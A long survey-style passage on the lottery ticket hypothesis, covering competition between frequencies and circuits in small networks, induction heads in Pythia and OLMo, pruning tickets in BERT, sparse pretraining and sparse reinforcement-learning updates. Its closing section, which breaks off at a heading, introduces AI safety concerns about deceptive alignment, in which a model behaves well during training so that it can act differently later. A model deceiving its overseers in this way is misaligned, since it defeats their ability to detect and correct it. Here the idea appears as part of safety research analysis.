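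Ding and colleagues drew ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the initial weights of the later layers and the choice of training examples. The stronger a frequency was in the initial embedding, the more often it survived training, with a correlation of 0.85. They then changed the initial strength of one frequency and left the others alone. That frequency nearly always survived if it started far above the average and rarely did if it started far below, so its initial strength was a cause of its survival.

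A frequency's growth over the first four training steps also helped predict whether it survived. A simple classifier that used this growth and the signal strength separated survivors from losers with 83.8% accuracy. Always predicting that a frequency dies could be about as accurate. For p = 59, a value Ding and colleagues used, there are 29 frequencies, so if three to five survive, that prediction is right 83% to 90% of the time. The classifier's score is impressive only if it was tested on roughly equal numbers of survivors and losers.

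In one experiment, Ding and colleagues built an embedding with two strong frequencies and reduced all the others to almost zero. The strongest frequency always survived, but training sometimes dropped the second strongest and revived one that had started near zero. These revivals don't fit a strict version of the selection conjecture, although the revived frequencies may have had some advantage in the later layers, which were still randomly initialized.

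The frequencies also affected one another. When Ding and colleagues removed all but one frequency from a network, it could not do the task. With two left, the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. The researchers modelled training with equations in which each frequency's growth depends on the current strength of the others. In the fitted equations, some pairs increase each other's growth and others reduce it, so a frequency's chance of surviving depends partly on which others are strong.

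Ding and colleagues compare their circles to winning tickets because a large enough random embedding already contains perfect circles. If the embedding has at least as many dimensions as there are numbers, some projection of it puts the numbers exactly on a circle. Other projections produce any other arrangement, including useless ones. As with random features, the embedding only provides a basis, and the information about circles comes from the choice of projection.

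### Grokking as the removal of losing features

A network trained on only some of the possible sums often groks, meaning it learns to get the rest right long after it has fitted its training examples. He et al. attribute the delay to the same competition between frequencies. They trained on 75% of the sums and used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

In the first stage, the network memorised its training examples. All the frequencies in each neuron grew, at different speeds, and together they fitted the training sums. Accuracy on the other sums reached about 70%, but only because addition gives the same answer in either order. The network could answer 5 + 9 if it had seen 9 + 5, but it failed on pairs it hadn't seen in either order. In the second stage, the leading frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay removed the others, and the loss on new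 sums fell sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay slowly removed what was left.

According to this account, performance on new sums improves late because the losing frequencies take time to disappear. The winning frequencies are ahead long before that, and a single dominant frequency was already visible in the neurons by the end of memorisation, at step 2,200.

Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023) used pruning to study grokking in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*. They trained a dense network on addition modulo 67 until it generalised, then deleted its smallest weights and reset the rest to their initial values. When they trained the resulting subnetwork, it could solve new sums almost as soon as it had learned the training examples. The delay between the two was shortest with 70% of the weights deleted. With 90% deleted, the subnetwork did not generalise.

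Two controls suggest that it matters which weights are left. Dense networks whose weights had the same overall magnitude as the subnetwork's did not generalise faster than usual. Neither did equally sparse networks pruned with SNIP, GraSP or SynFlow, which choose their masks before training.

The effect of mask timing is harder to reconcile with the selection conjecture. When Minegishi and colleagues took masks before about epoch 25,000, while the dense network had not yet generalised, the resulting subnetworks never fully generalised. If the weights of the final circuit had been ahead from the start, an earlier mask should have included most of them. The set of weights that the mask kept also changed fastest while the dense network was beginning to generalise.

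This could mean that training assembles the circuit only at that point. Or the right frequencies may have been ahead all along, but magnitude pruning couldn't isolate them while the network still had large weights devoted to memorising. The early lead of the winning frequencies in He and colleagues' network makes the second explanation plausible. The comparison is loose, though, because their network had 512 hidden neurons while Minegishi and colleagues' had 48, and the two groups trained on different shares of the data.

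Another of their experiments supports it. They used edge-popup to delete weights from a network that had only memorised its training examples, leaving the remaining weights unchanged, and the network then generalised. The weights needed for the general solution were therefore present before the network showed any sign of generalising. As with other masks, though, the search for which weights to delete may have supplied much of the solution.

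### Codes for Boolean formulae

*Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* examines a task with a different kind of solution. The network has to evaluate a formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)" from a list of true and false values. Each group of four variables is a clause, and the formula is true if all the variables in at least one clause are true.

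A single neuron can detect a clause. If true is 1 and false is 0, ReLU(A + B + C + D − 3) is 1 when all four variables are true and 0 otherwise. Trained networks use rough versions of this. Neurons that raise the output have positive weights on all four variables of a clause, and neurons that lower it have one positive weight and three negative ones. The paper calls these sign patterns codes. (The network also has an embedding layer, so the weights in question are each neuron's effective weights on the original variables.)

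Each pairing of a neuron with a clause is a site where a code could form. A site is a near-code if at most one of its weights has the wrong sign before training. For example, if a neuron that raises the output starts with weights of 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 on the clause's four variables, the site is a near-code because only the −0.1 has the wrong sign.

In dense networks with 32 neurons, 59.4% of the sites that ended up with codes had started as near-codes, compared with 38.9% of all sites, so near-codes turned into codes about 2.3 times as often as other sites. The remaining 40% or so of the final codes grew from sites that started further from being codes.

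The two kinds of code could account for some of the difference. Of the 16 possible sign patterns, 5 are within one sign of the all-positive code, but 11 are within one sign of a code with a single positive weight. If neurons of the second kind also end up with codes more often, starting near a code would seem to help more than it does. But in the pruned networks, when each kind is considered separately, the sites that ended up with codes had still started closer to them, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

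Many near-codes failed because their neuron had other near-codes too. A neuron with positive weights on A to H could respond to both clauses of the example, but it would also respond when only A, B, E and F were true, which should count as false. The more near-codes a neuron had at the start, the more likely training was to reject any given one. Whether a near-code survived training therefore depended on the neuron's other weights as well as on how close the site was to its code.

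The paper also tests lottery tickets. To choose a mask, the experimenters trained a dense 32-neuron network and kept the half of its first-layer weights that mattered most to the loss. The table compares the average results of the resulting subnetworks and others over 15 runs.

| Network | First-layer weights | Test accuracy | Final codes that started as near-codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, dense | 256 | 70.7% | 60.9% |
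| 32 neurons, random mask | 256 | 73.6% | 54.6% |
| 32 neurons, ticket with initial weights | 256 | 76.7% | 69.3% |
| 32 neurons, ticket rewound to epoch 10 | 256 | 76.9% | 78.9% |
| 32 neurons, dense | 512 | 77.1% | 59.4% |

With half the weights, the ticket nearly matches the dense network, but the random mask does not. Both masks leave about 37% of all sites as near-codes, but the ticket's near-codes are in the places where codes later form.

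This is weaker evidence for the selection conjecture than it may appear. The mask came from a trained network and already reflects where the codes were in that network, so it is not surprising that the remaining weights suit those places. The dense network's 59.4% is the figure that describes ordinary training.

Even with the mask, the initial weights did not fully determine which neurons the codes formed in. The ticket recovered 53% of the dense network's codes in the same neurons, compared with 20% for the random mask. The other codes often formed in a different neuron. In one run, a neuron that would have had four codes kept three, and the fourth clause's code formed in a neuron with fewer codes.

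Deleting weights also changes the starting point, because the embedding layer makes each first-layer weight affect a neuron's effective weights on many variables. Removing some of them therefore alters all the sites on that neuron. For this reason, the paper warns against treating a ticket as "a finished sparse circuit already sitting in the initial weights". It also does not claim that these codes exist in other kinds of network. The experiments used only formulae of this type and went up to 256 neurons.

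### Three induction circuits in one transformer

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) studied competition between circuits with several parts. The transformers read pairs of tokens such as "a b, g h, c d", then a single token such as "g". The correct continuation is "h", because "h" followed "g" earlier.

Transformers solve this with an induction circuit, which uses attention heads in two layers. The first head attends to the previous position, so that the position of "h" also holds a record of the "g" before it. The second head attends to a position whose record matches the current token. The output layer then reads out the token at that position. In a two-layer model, Musat and colleagues found that these three steps alone gave 75% accuracy, and that removing any one of them reduced it to 5% or less.

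A model with three layers and one head in each has three ways to build this circuit. Musat and colleagues assigned a strength to each step:

| Circuit | Look back | Match | Read out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1 and 2 | α | β | γ |
| Layers 1 and 3 | α | β′ | γ′ |
| Layers 2 and 3 | α′ | β″ | γ′ |

They trained several thousand models, each starting with random values of β and β″ between 0 and 0.6 and with the other strengths at zero. They then tested which of the three circuits performed best on its own.

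No circuit works at the start, because each lacks at least two of its steps. Training can still make progress because a head with no preference attends equally to the current position and all earlier ones, so it picks up a little of the previous token. A matching step that is already in place can make some use of this, so improving the look-back step reduces the loss.

The two starting values largely determined which circuit won. At the edge of the region where the circuit in layers 2 and 3 won, a very small change in either value was enough to change the winner. The boundary between the other two circuits was blurred. Musat and colleagues attribute this to the look-back step those two share, so progress on one also helps the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 conflicts with both. It needs the head in layer 2 to look back, while the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs the same head to match.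 It also needs the head in layer 3 to match against records from a different layer than in the circuit in layers 1 and 3.

The initial strength of a circuit's own steps did not fully predict whether it won. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 tended to win when β″, the strength of one of its own steps, was large. But the circuit in layers 1 and 3 contains neither of the steps that varied, and it seemed to benefit from a larger β, which belongs to a rival. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed a large β and also a large β″, which belongs to the circuit in layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues suggest that a large β″ encourages the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which holds back the one in layers 1 and 3 and so leaves room for the one in layers 1 and 2. The training curves of 12 models appear to fit this explanation, but Musat and colleagues did not test it separately.

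These models are much simpler than ordinary transformers. Their starting weights were zero except for two chosen strengths, and after every training step Musat and colleagues removed any change that did not belong to the seven strengths in the table. Ordinary random weights would give every strength a small starting value and add much that is unrelated to induction. If the sizes of the two starting strengths don't predict which circuit wins here, the sizes of initial weights are unlikely to predict it in a full model.

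The two-layer experiments are closer to ordinary training. Musat and colleagues described the model's attention and output weights with 28 interpretable directions, and only four of them grew much. Three carried out the steps of the induction circuit, and the fourth memorised fixed pairs, such as "Turing" after "Alan". When they trained only these four directions, the learning curves were nearly the same as in unrestricted training, and they call the four a winning ticket.

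This is direct evidence that dense training can concentrate on a small part of what is available. That part is not a ticket in Frankle and Carbin's sense, because a direction here is a pattern across many weights rather than a subset of them. It also doesn't depend on luck, since the same four directions exist in every model with this design, whatever its initial weights, and they grow because the task requires them.

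The data can decide the competition too. The memorising direction is the easiest to learn, and once it works, the examples it handles no longer push the model to improve its induction circuit. Musat and colleagues proved that, with a large vocabulary, the gradient for that circuit falls to a fraction

f_r + (1 − f_r) · f_v

of its former size. Here f_r is the share of questions about rare tokens, whose pairs the model cannot memorise, and f_v is the share of the remaining questions in which a familiar token has an unfamiliar partner. If both are 10%, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the induction circuit learns from less than a fifth of the original signal. Two models with identical initial weights could therefore favour different circuits if they trained on different text.

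### A head start and a working part

The things that compete in these experiments are quite different from one another, and so are the reasons why a promising candidate can lose.

| Task | What training selects | What helps at the start | Why a favourite can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, each neuron | One of 11 frequencies | Large magnitude and well-aligned phases | A smaller frequency is better aligned |
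| Modular addition, shared embedding | A few frequencies for the whole network | A strong signal and fast early growth | Other frequencies help or hinder it |
| Boolean formulae | The neurons that carry each clause's code | Signs that are nearly right | The neuron is crowded |
| Copying from earlier text | A pair of attention heads | Certain strong matching steps, including some in rival circuits | Circuits share some steps and conflict over others |

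None of the circuits that eventually win works before training. The modular addition network that He and colleagues trained on part of the data started at about 5% accuracy, close to the 4.3% expected from guessing. A neuron with one wrong sign in an all-positive code responds most strongly when one of the four variables is false, so its answer is wrong. In the three-layer transformer, every circuit starts with at least two steps missing. This evidence supports the claim that initial weights give some circuits a head start, but not the claim that working circuits exist before training.

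A head start is also much harder to notice than a working part. Someone looking for a finished dog detector can show the network pictures of dogs and see which neurons respond, but recognising a head start requires knowing what the finished circuit will look like. For example, He and colleagues knew to break the weights into frequencies, and the work on Boolean formulae measured distances to codes that earlier research had identified. Using those distances and the early movements of sites, researchers could choose masks that recovered more codes than standard pruning. Nobody has a comparable list of codes to look for in a network that recognises photographs.

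Frankle and Carbin's conjecture combines two ideas that these experiments separate. The first is that the initial weights influence which part of the network learns to perform the task. The results on modular addition support this strongly, and those on the other two tasks support it with complications. The second is that training succeeds because some part happened to be well initialised, which Frankle and Carbin suggested as the reason large networks are easier to train. This idea has much less support. In modular addition, some circuits win whichever initial weights are drawn, although a different draw changes which ones.

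The Boolean formulae provide the best hint in favour of the second idea. With the same number of first-layer weights, 32 neurons with a random mask did better than 16 dense neurons (73.6% against 70.7%). More neurons mean more sites, so it's more likely that some start close to a code. But more neurons also reduce crowding, which would help even if no site started with an advantage, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

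Thériault (2025), in *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, analysed a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple network that learns to generate data like its training examples. The training data came from a second network of the same type. When the learner had more hidden units than it needed, only some of them came to resemble the second network's hidden units. Thériault offers this as a toy model of the lottery ticket hypothesis. It is evidence for selection, because it shows that an oversized network can leave many of its units unused, but it does not show whether initial weights determined which units those were.

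Testing whether success depends on luck would require weakening every promising candidate at once and seeing whether training suffers. Ding and colleagues took a step toward this test by leaving only two strong frequencies in an embedding. The network needs about three frequencies to do the task well, so training had to strengthen at least one that started near zero.

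## What pretraining and fine-tuning of language models show

A language model begins as a transformer with random weights. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token in billions or trillions of tokens of ordinary text, and fine-tuning then adjusts it for particular tasks. The claim that a model contained an ability "before training" could therefore refer to the random network before pretraining or the pretrained network before fine-tuning.

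This difference is easy to miss because papers on fine-tuning often write θ₀ for the pretrained weights. The same formula, m⊙θ₀, can therefore describe a subnetwork with lucky random weights in one paper and a subnetwork with pretrained weights in another.

### Induction heads in three language models

The most useful evidence about the random network comes from following circuits through pretraining. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) does this for induction heads, which find the token to copy in an induction circuit.

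Xu tested checkpoints of three open models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers with about a billion weights each. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion weights, of which it uses about one billion for each token.

The test used 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens, each containing a token A followed by a token B, then filler, then A again. Because the tokens were random, knowing which words usually go together didn't help. Xu measured each head's attention from the second A to B and divided it by the head's average attention to other positions. A head that doesn't respond to the pattern has a ratio of about 1. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its ratio was 50 or more, which means that at least about a sixth of its attention from the second A goes to B.

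| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Tokens in the whole training run | 300 billion | 3.0 trillion | 5.1 trillion |
| Earliest checkpoint tested | 2 million | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| At least three induction heads by | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |
| About two-thirds of the final heads found by | 2% of training | 0.3% of training | 0.8% of training |
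| Overlap of the earliest and final sets | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

The circuits have only three or four heads at the end of training, so two-thirds of a circuit is two or three heads. The overlap in the last row is the Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It would be 0.29 if the sets shared two of seven distinct heads. That is much more than chance, since two random sets of four heads from Pythia's 128 would usually share none. But most of the heads involved were induction heads at only one of the two times.

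The strongest induction head in the final Pythia model is head 4 in layer 4. The middle column below gives an estimate of how many independent directions its output varies in.

| Tokens seen | Directions in the output | Induction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 134 million | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48 | 172 |
| 21 billion | 36 | 151 |
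| 80 billion | 26 | 148 |
| 300 billion | 28 | 182 |

At the first checkpoint, when Pythia's weights were still almost random, this head did not attend more strongly to the right position than to others. No other head passed the test then either, which is evidence against an induction circuit being present before training. The head's output became more varied at around half a billion tokens, well before the head learned the induction pattern.

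This head kept its role to the end, but others did not. One head in layer 6 of OLMoE had a ratio of 156 at the first available checkpoint and 1 at the last. Another head's ratio fell from 165 to 3, while that of a head in layer 9 rose from 25 to 165. Pythia also lost strong early heads and gained new ones. OLMo only gained them, and its overlap is low because two of its three final heads became strong late.

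A head can stop showing the induction pattern and still contribute to induction, so Xu also switched heads off and measured how often the model predicted B. Switching off the Pythia heads that later lost the pattern lowered that rate by 10.2 percentage points early in training but did not lower it at the end. By then, those heads had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text.

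By contrast, the layer 6 head in OLMoE had shifted from attending to B to attending to the earlier A, and finding the earlier A is also a step in induction. Removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, more than half of the 4–5% that the models scored on this artificial test by then. Some of the turnover therefore comes from heads changing roles within the circuit. Testing for attention to B also misses heads that only ever attend to the earlier A, such as one in layer 3 of OLMoE whose removal lowered accuracy by 3.2 points.

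### Whether initial luck fixes the circuit

In Pythia and OLMoE, the heads that have clearly taken on the job after roughly the first percent of training are a poor guide to which heads do it at the end. The random initial weights come even earlier, so they are probably no better a guide. These results don't fit a simple version of the selection conjecture, in which some heads start with an advantage, take on the job first and keep it. In the toy transformers of Musat and colleagues, by contrast, two starting strengths largely determined which pair of heads took on the job.

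Initial luck could still matter indirectly. The heads that join late may have started with an advantage that became useful only once the rest of the network had changed. An attention ratio of 1.0 doesn't rule this out, because such an advantage can exist in a head's weights without affecting where the head attends.

All the heads in a layer have the same design, so swapping all the initial weights of two heads in that layer and training on the same data in the same order would produce the same network with those two heads swapped, apart from rounding. For a fixed sequence of data, the initial weights therefore determine which head in a layer learns which function. It is an open question whether the same head would usually learn the same function if the data were shuffled.

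Nobody has tested this in models of this size. Ding and colleagues answered a similar question for modular addition by training 50 networks from each random embedding, but each of Xu's three models comes from a single training run. In earlier work, Xu trained a much smaller model with six random seeds and found that different heads did the same job across seeds. This shows that chance plays a part, but not how much of it comes from the initial weights.

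The checkpoints are another limitation. The earliest public checkpoint for OLMo comes after two billion tokens, and the earliest for OLMoE comes after 20 billion, when its induction heads had already formed. Only Pythia has checkpoints close to initialisation, but Xu did not try to predict its eventual induction heads from their initial weights.

### Ticket experiments on transformers

Pruning experiments test whether a subnetwork could have trained well, regardless of what happened inside the dense network. The first such experiments on transformers used translation models. In 2019, Yu and colleagues found that transformers cut to a third of their size could perform almost as well as the full models, according to *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024).

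*Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture* (Brix, Bahar and Ney, 2020) compared different starting values for the weights left after pruning. The model had 60 million weights and learned to translate English into German from 4.5 million sentence pairs. The dense model scored 26.8 BLEU.

| Weights deleted | Reset to initialisation | Rewound to iteration 25,000 | Only the signs from iteration 25,000 | Gradual pruning, no reset |
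|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26.2 | 26.9 | 27.0 | 26.7 |
| 50% | 25.4 | 26.6 | 26.7 | 26.4 |
| 80% | 23.2 | 24.8 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| 90% | 20.9 | 21.7 | 21.6 | 22.9 |

Resetting to the random initial weights lost 0.6 points with only a fifth of the weights deleted. Rewinding to iteration 25,000, which is 5% of the way through training, worked well until more than half were deleted. The larger image networks showed the same pattern.

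Signs mattered here too. In the fourth column, Brix and colleagues gave all the surviving weights in a layer the same magnitude and kept only their signs, with little or no loss up to 60% pruning. Random signs lowered the score at 50% pruning from 26.7 to 24.6. They say this shows the importance of the initial signs, but the signs came from the rewinding point, after the network had already trained. They also took the rewound weights from the latest pruned run instead of the original dense one, so by the later rounds these weights had probably been trained for more than 25,000 iterations.

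The best-known experiment of this kind on a language model started from weights much further from random. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (Chen, Frankle and colleagues, 2020) applied iterative magnitude pruning to the fine-tuning of BERT, a pretrained model with 110 million weights, and reset the surviving weights to their pretrained values after each round. The resulting subnetworks matched the full BERT with 40% to 90% of the weights deleted, depending on the task, and did not need rewinding to a later point in training.

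The table shows some of their results. The scores are accuracies, except those for question answering, which are F1 scores (a measure of overlap with the correct answer).

| Task | Weights deleted | Full BERT | Ticket, pretrained weights | Same mask, shuffled pretrained weights | Same mask, random weights | Random mask, pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 70% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 70.1 | 61.0 | 67.5 |
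| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 90% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 77.0 | 76.3 |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 60% | 92.1 | 91.9 | 82.6 | 80.2 | 83.1 |
| Answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 40% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 24.2 | 18.6 | 31.8 |

The column with random weights shows that the success of these tickets depends on what BERT learned in pretraining. On SQuAD, the same mask's score falls from 87.7 to 18.6 when random weights replace the pretrained ones. This control doesn't show that random transformers lack tickets, because a dense BERT with random weights would presumably also do badly after only two passes through the data.

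Chen and colleagues note that BERT does not need rewinding, a requirement that was the biggest caveat of earlier work. Pretraining could equally be described as the rewinding, since the subnetwork starts from weights that the dense network reached through training. That training was far longer than the few percent of a run used for image networks.

When Chen and colleagues chose the mask using BERT's pretraining task, filling in missing words, a subnetwork with 70% of the weights deleted also worked for the other tasks. Masks chosen using individual tasks mostly didn't transfer. A parallel study, *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020), removed whole attention heads and layers. Chen and colleagues report that supposedly good and bad subnetworks performed about equally well in that setting.

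### Sparse pretraining with billions of weights

No published work seems to have tested the original hypothesis on a language model at or near frontier scale. Iterative magnitude pruning would take about ten full pretraining runs to reduce such a model to a tenth of its weights. The existence theorems of Otsuka and colleagues cannot replace such a test, since they concern untrained subnetworks of random transformers without normalisation layers.

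The largest recent experiments on sparse pretraining address a different question, because they let the mask change as the model trains. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained about 500 sparse and dense LLaMA 2-style models on web text. At regular intervals, their method deletes the smallest weights and activates the same number of others at random. The largest models had the dimensions of a dense network with 7.68 billion weights. At 87.5% sparsity, for example, such a network uses 960 million of them.

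The models trained on at most 2.6 billion different tokens, repeated for up to 16 passes. Under these conditions, the best sparse models matched the accuracy of dense ones with about an eighth to a tenth of the training computation. Wu and colleagues think sparse training gets more out of repeated data because it spreads the updates over a larger pool of weights. The result is good for sparse training, but it is little evidence for or against the lottery ticket hypothesis, because the final subnetwork didn't exist as a fixed set of connections at the start.

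Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, come closer to testing fixed masks. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Their moving-mask method brought a one-billion-weight model to 15.61, almost level with the dense model's 15.56. With 350 million weights, they also tried masks that stay fixed throughout:

| Weights kept | Fixed mask | Older method with random regrowth | New method with random regrowth |
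|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.90 | 24.71 | 21.61 |
| 20% | 25.40 | 27.87 | 23.93 |
| 10% | 27.44 | 28.96 | 25.85 |

The older method of moving the mask did worse than a fixed mask, so moving the mask doesn't help by itself. The standard optimiser gave newly activated weights steps that were much too large, and the new method corrects this. It also raises the learning rate for sparse networks. The fixed-mask models apparently didn't get this increase, which may explain part of the new method's lead over them. Xiao and colleagues didn't choose the fixed masks by pruning a trained model, so these aren't lottery tickets either.

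Other methods keep some dense training. In *The Journey Matters* (2025), models that started dense and were gradually pruned reached about the same loss as dense models whose size matched the pruned models' average number of weights over training. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) tested a pattern with two zeros in every group of four numbers, which current hardware can exploit, on models with one and seven billion weights. Sparsity made the models slightly worse, but mixing in dense training steps made up the difference. The best ratio of sparse to dense steps was 1:1 for the smaller model and 1:3.5 for the larger.

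As recently as October 2026, Nittala and colleagues wrote that masks fixed at initialisation often perform worse than methods that start with a dense network. Their own method also starts with a dense network, and they tested it on only one language model, GPT-2. We still don't know whether a large, randomly initialised transformer contains a sparse subnetwork that could be pretrained successfully on its own.

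### Small updates in reinforcement learning

Much more is known about fine-tuning. The usual approach, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model usually produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten published models before and after reinforcement learning and counted the weights that changed by more than 0.00001.

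Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged even after more than 8,000 training steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread across nearly every weight matrix in similar proportions.

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs from the same starting point, updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. One used DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and the other used PRIME, which also rewards steps within an answer. Average scores were slightly higher than in the first runs, rising from 40.3 to 41.9 with DPO and from 69.8 to 72.2 on mathematics problems with PRIME. The final weights were almost the same as after full training, and identical with a looser tolerance of 0.0001, although that is weaker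 evidence if few weights move that far during training.

This resembles a winning ticket, since a subnetwork chosen after training succeeds when trained again from its starting values. But the other weights kept their pretrained values and continued to do most of the computation. Training the subnetwork "in isolation" here means freezing the rest of the network, whereas Frankle and Carbin removed it.

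The set of weights that changed was partly reproducible. Two runs with different random seeds each changed about 37% of the weights, and about 60% of those changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as a sign that the pretrained model has a partly transferable structure. They attribute the small number of changes mainly to training on text close to what the model already produces. In support of this, supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers also left about 91% of the weights unchanged.

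Rounding is a less interesting explanation for some of this. Models usually compute in BF16, a 16-bit number format that cannot represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% of the BF16 values stay the same from one step to the next. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its BF16 value changes. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, that takes around 26 steps in the same direction.

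So a weight that appears unchanged may have been receiving updates. Miahi and Belilovsky cite another group's finding that the sparsity disappears when all of training uses 32-bit numbers. Rounding could also account for part of the overlap between runs, because small weights need smaller changes to cross the rounding threshold, and both runs start with the same small weights.

Rounding probably does not fully explain why the updates are sparse. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) argues that low precision makes an existing bias more visible. In its experiments, the weights that reinforcement learning changed overlapped less than expected by chance with those most important to the main directions of the pretrained weight matrices. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) confirms that updates are sparse in BF16 but finds that they become less so as training continues. It also reports that different reinforcement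 learning runs take different shortcuts through weight space, which makes a single special subnetwork less likely.

### Training a random one percent

If a special subnetwork did all the learning, training a random set of weights should fail. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) tested this prediction on three versions of the Qwen2.5 language model, two with about 0.5 billion weights and one with 1.5 billion. They used reinforcement learning to train a random 1% of the weights in each matrix and froze the rest at their pretrained values. The tasks were school mathematics, competition mathematics and sorting lists of names.

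Of 20 random masks, each selecting 1% of the weights to train, nearly all did as well as training every weight, or better. Any two masks had a Jaccard overlap of only about 0.005, as expected from random selection at 1%. It is more surprising that almost any choice worked. Smaller sets needed much higher learning rates, 0.0001 at 1% compared with 0.000001 for full training.

Performance held up down to roughly 0.05% of the weights, about 250,000 in the smaller models, and collapsed at around 0.01% and below. Choosing weights at random also worked better than choosing the same number from only the first or last layer. However, training with the masks failed more often than usual, and nobody has shown that the result extends to much larger models or to longer training on harder tasks.

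Adewuyi and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changes a model's behaviour only slightly at each step, and that only a few directions in weight space matter for those changes. In one experiment they estimated about 44 such directions among 490 million weights. If each direction involves a little of nearly every weight, a large enough random sample of weights can reproduce movement along all of them. This explains why many masks work, but not why training in the smaller models already broke down with about 49,000 adjustable weights, a thousand times more than 44.

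The random mask contributes very little in the *Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, although the name suggests a broader version of the original lottery ticket hypothesis. The 99% of the weights that the mask leaves frozen already contain a working language model, and they are valuable because they were pretrained. When Zhong and Andreas instead froze the middle layers of a randomly initialized transformer, the stories it learned to write made little sense.

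### Task experts around pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, dispensed with gradients altogether. They added random noise to all the weights of a pretrained model and checked whether it got better at a task. For a model with weights θ and a score s, they define the solution density as

δ(m) = probability that s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m

where ε is normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.005 in these experiments, and m is the required improvement. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights, this probability rose steadily with size. The improved models were mostly specialists. Noise that helped with one of seven tasks, which included mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, often made the model worse at others.

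To exploit this, Gan and Isola tried thousands of random changes to a model's weights, kept the 50 versions that scored best on a small training set, and combined their answers by voting. With equal training computation, this mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning in models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. Voting accounts for a good part of the success, since the single best version did much worse on its own and voting also improved the standard methods.

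Some of the gains were also superficial. With this method, a three-billion-weight model reached 86.7% accuracy on school mathematics problems. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems that it had got wrong. An "expert" in this sense may be little more than a version of the model that formats its answers correctly.

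The control most relevant to the lottery ticket question applied the same random guessing to networks without pretraining. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, these networks scored near zero at every size tested. Among pretrained models, the method failed with the smallest version of GPT-2, helped a little at 0.5 billion weights and worked much better from about 1.5 billion. Gan and Isola consider this compatible with the original hypothesis, which concerns the random starting weights, and describe the surroundings of pretrained weights as a different regime.

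The control shows that the abundance of nearby experts in large pretrained models doesn't come from their random initial weights. It doesn't refute the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, though. Adding a little noise to a random network tests only networks close to it, whereas a mask that deletes half the weights moves the network a long way, and a search guided by labelled examples can choose among far more than 5,000 masks.

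A smaller experiment by Gan and Isola isolates the effect of pretraining. They made 1,000 small random changes to the weights of a simple network that predicts the next value of a curve, and looked for versions that could continue a straight line. Without pretraining, changing the random initial weights hardly affected the predictions, and no change produced a good solution. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other curves, different changes produced different kinds of continuation, including good straight lines. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted them almost perfectly, and the changes added little. The variety of solutions near the trained weights therefore came from the variety of the training data.

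## Whether random networks contain deceptive circuits

AI safety researchers took an interest in lottery tickets because they worried that training could produce agents nobody intended. If training builds circuits piece by piece, it must build any harmful circuit that way too, and people might be able to notice or prevent this. But if training mostly selects among circuits that exist at initialisation, harmful ones may already be among them.

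Wentworth thinks this difference between selection and construction matters most for safety. His extreme case is Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner that starts with every possible computer program, including deceptive agents, and discounts those that mispredict the data. Biological evolution, by contrast, took a long time to produce anything much like an agent.

Deception here means behaving well in training in order to act differently later. *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment?* compares a deceptive model to a student at an etiquette school who only wants to eat sweets and uses good manners to graduate quickly and go back to eating them.

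### Demski's argument

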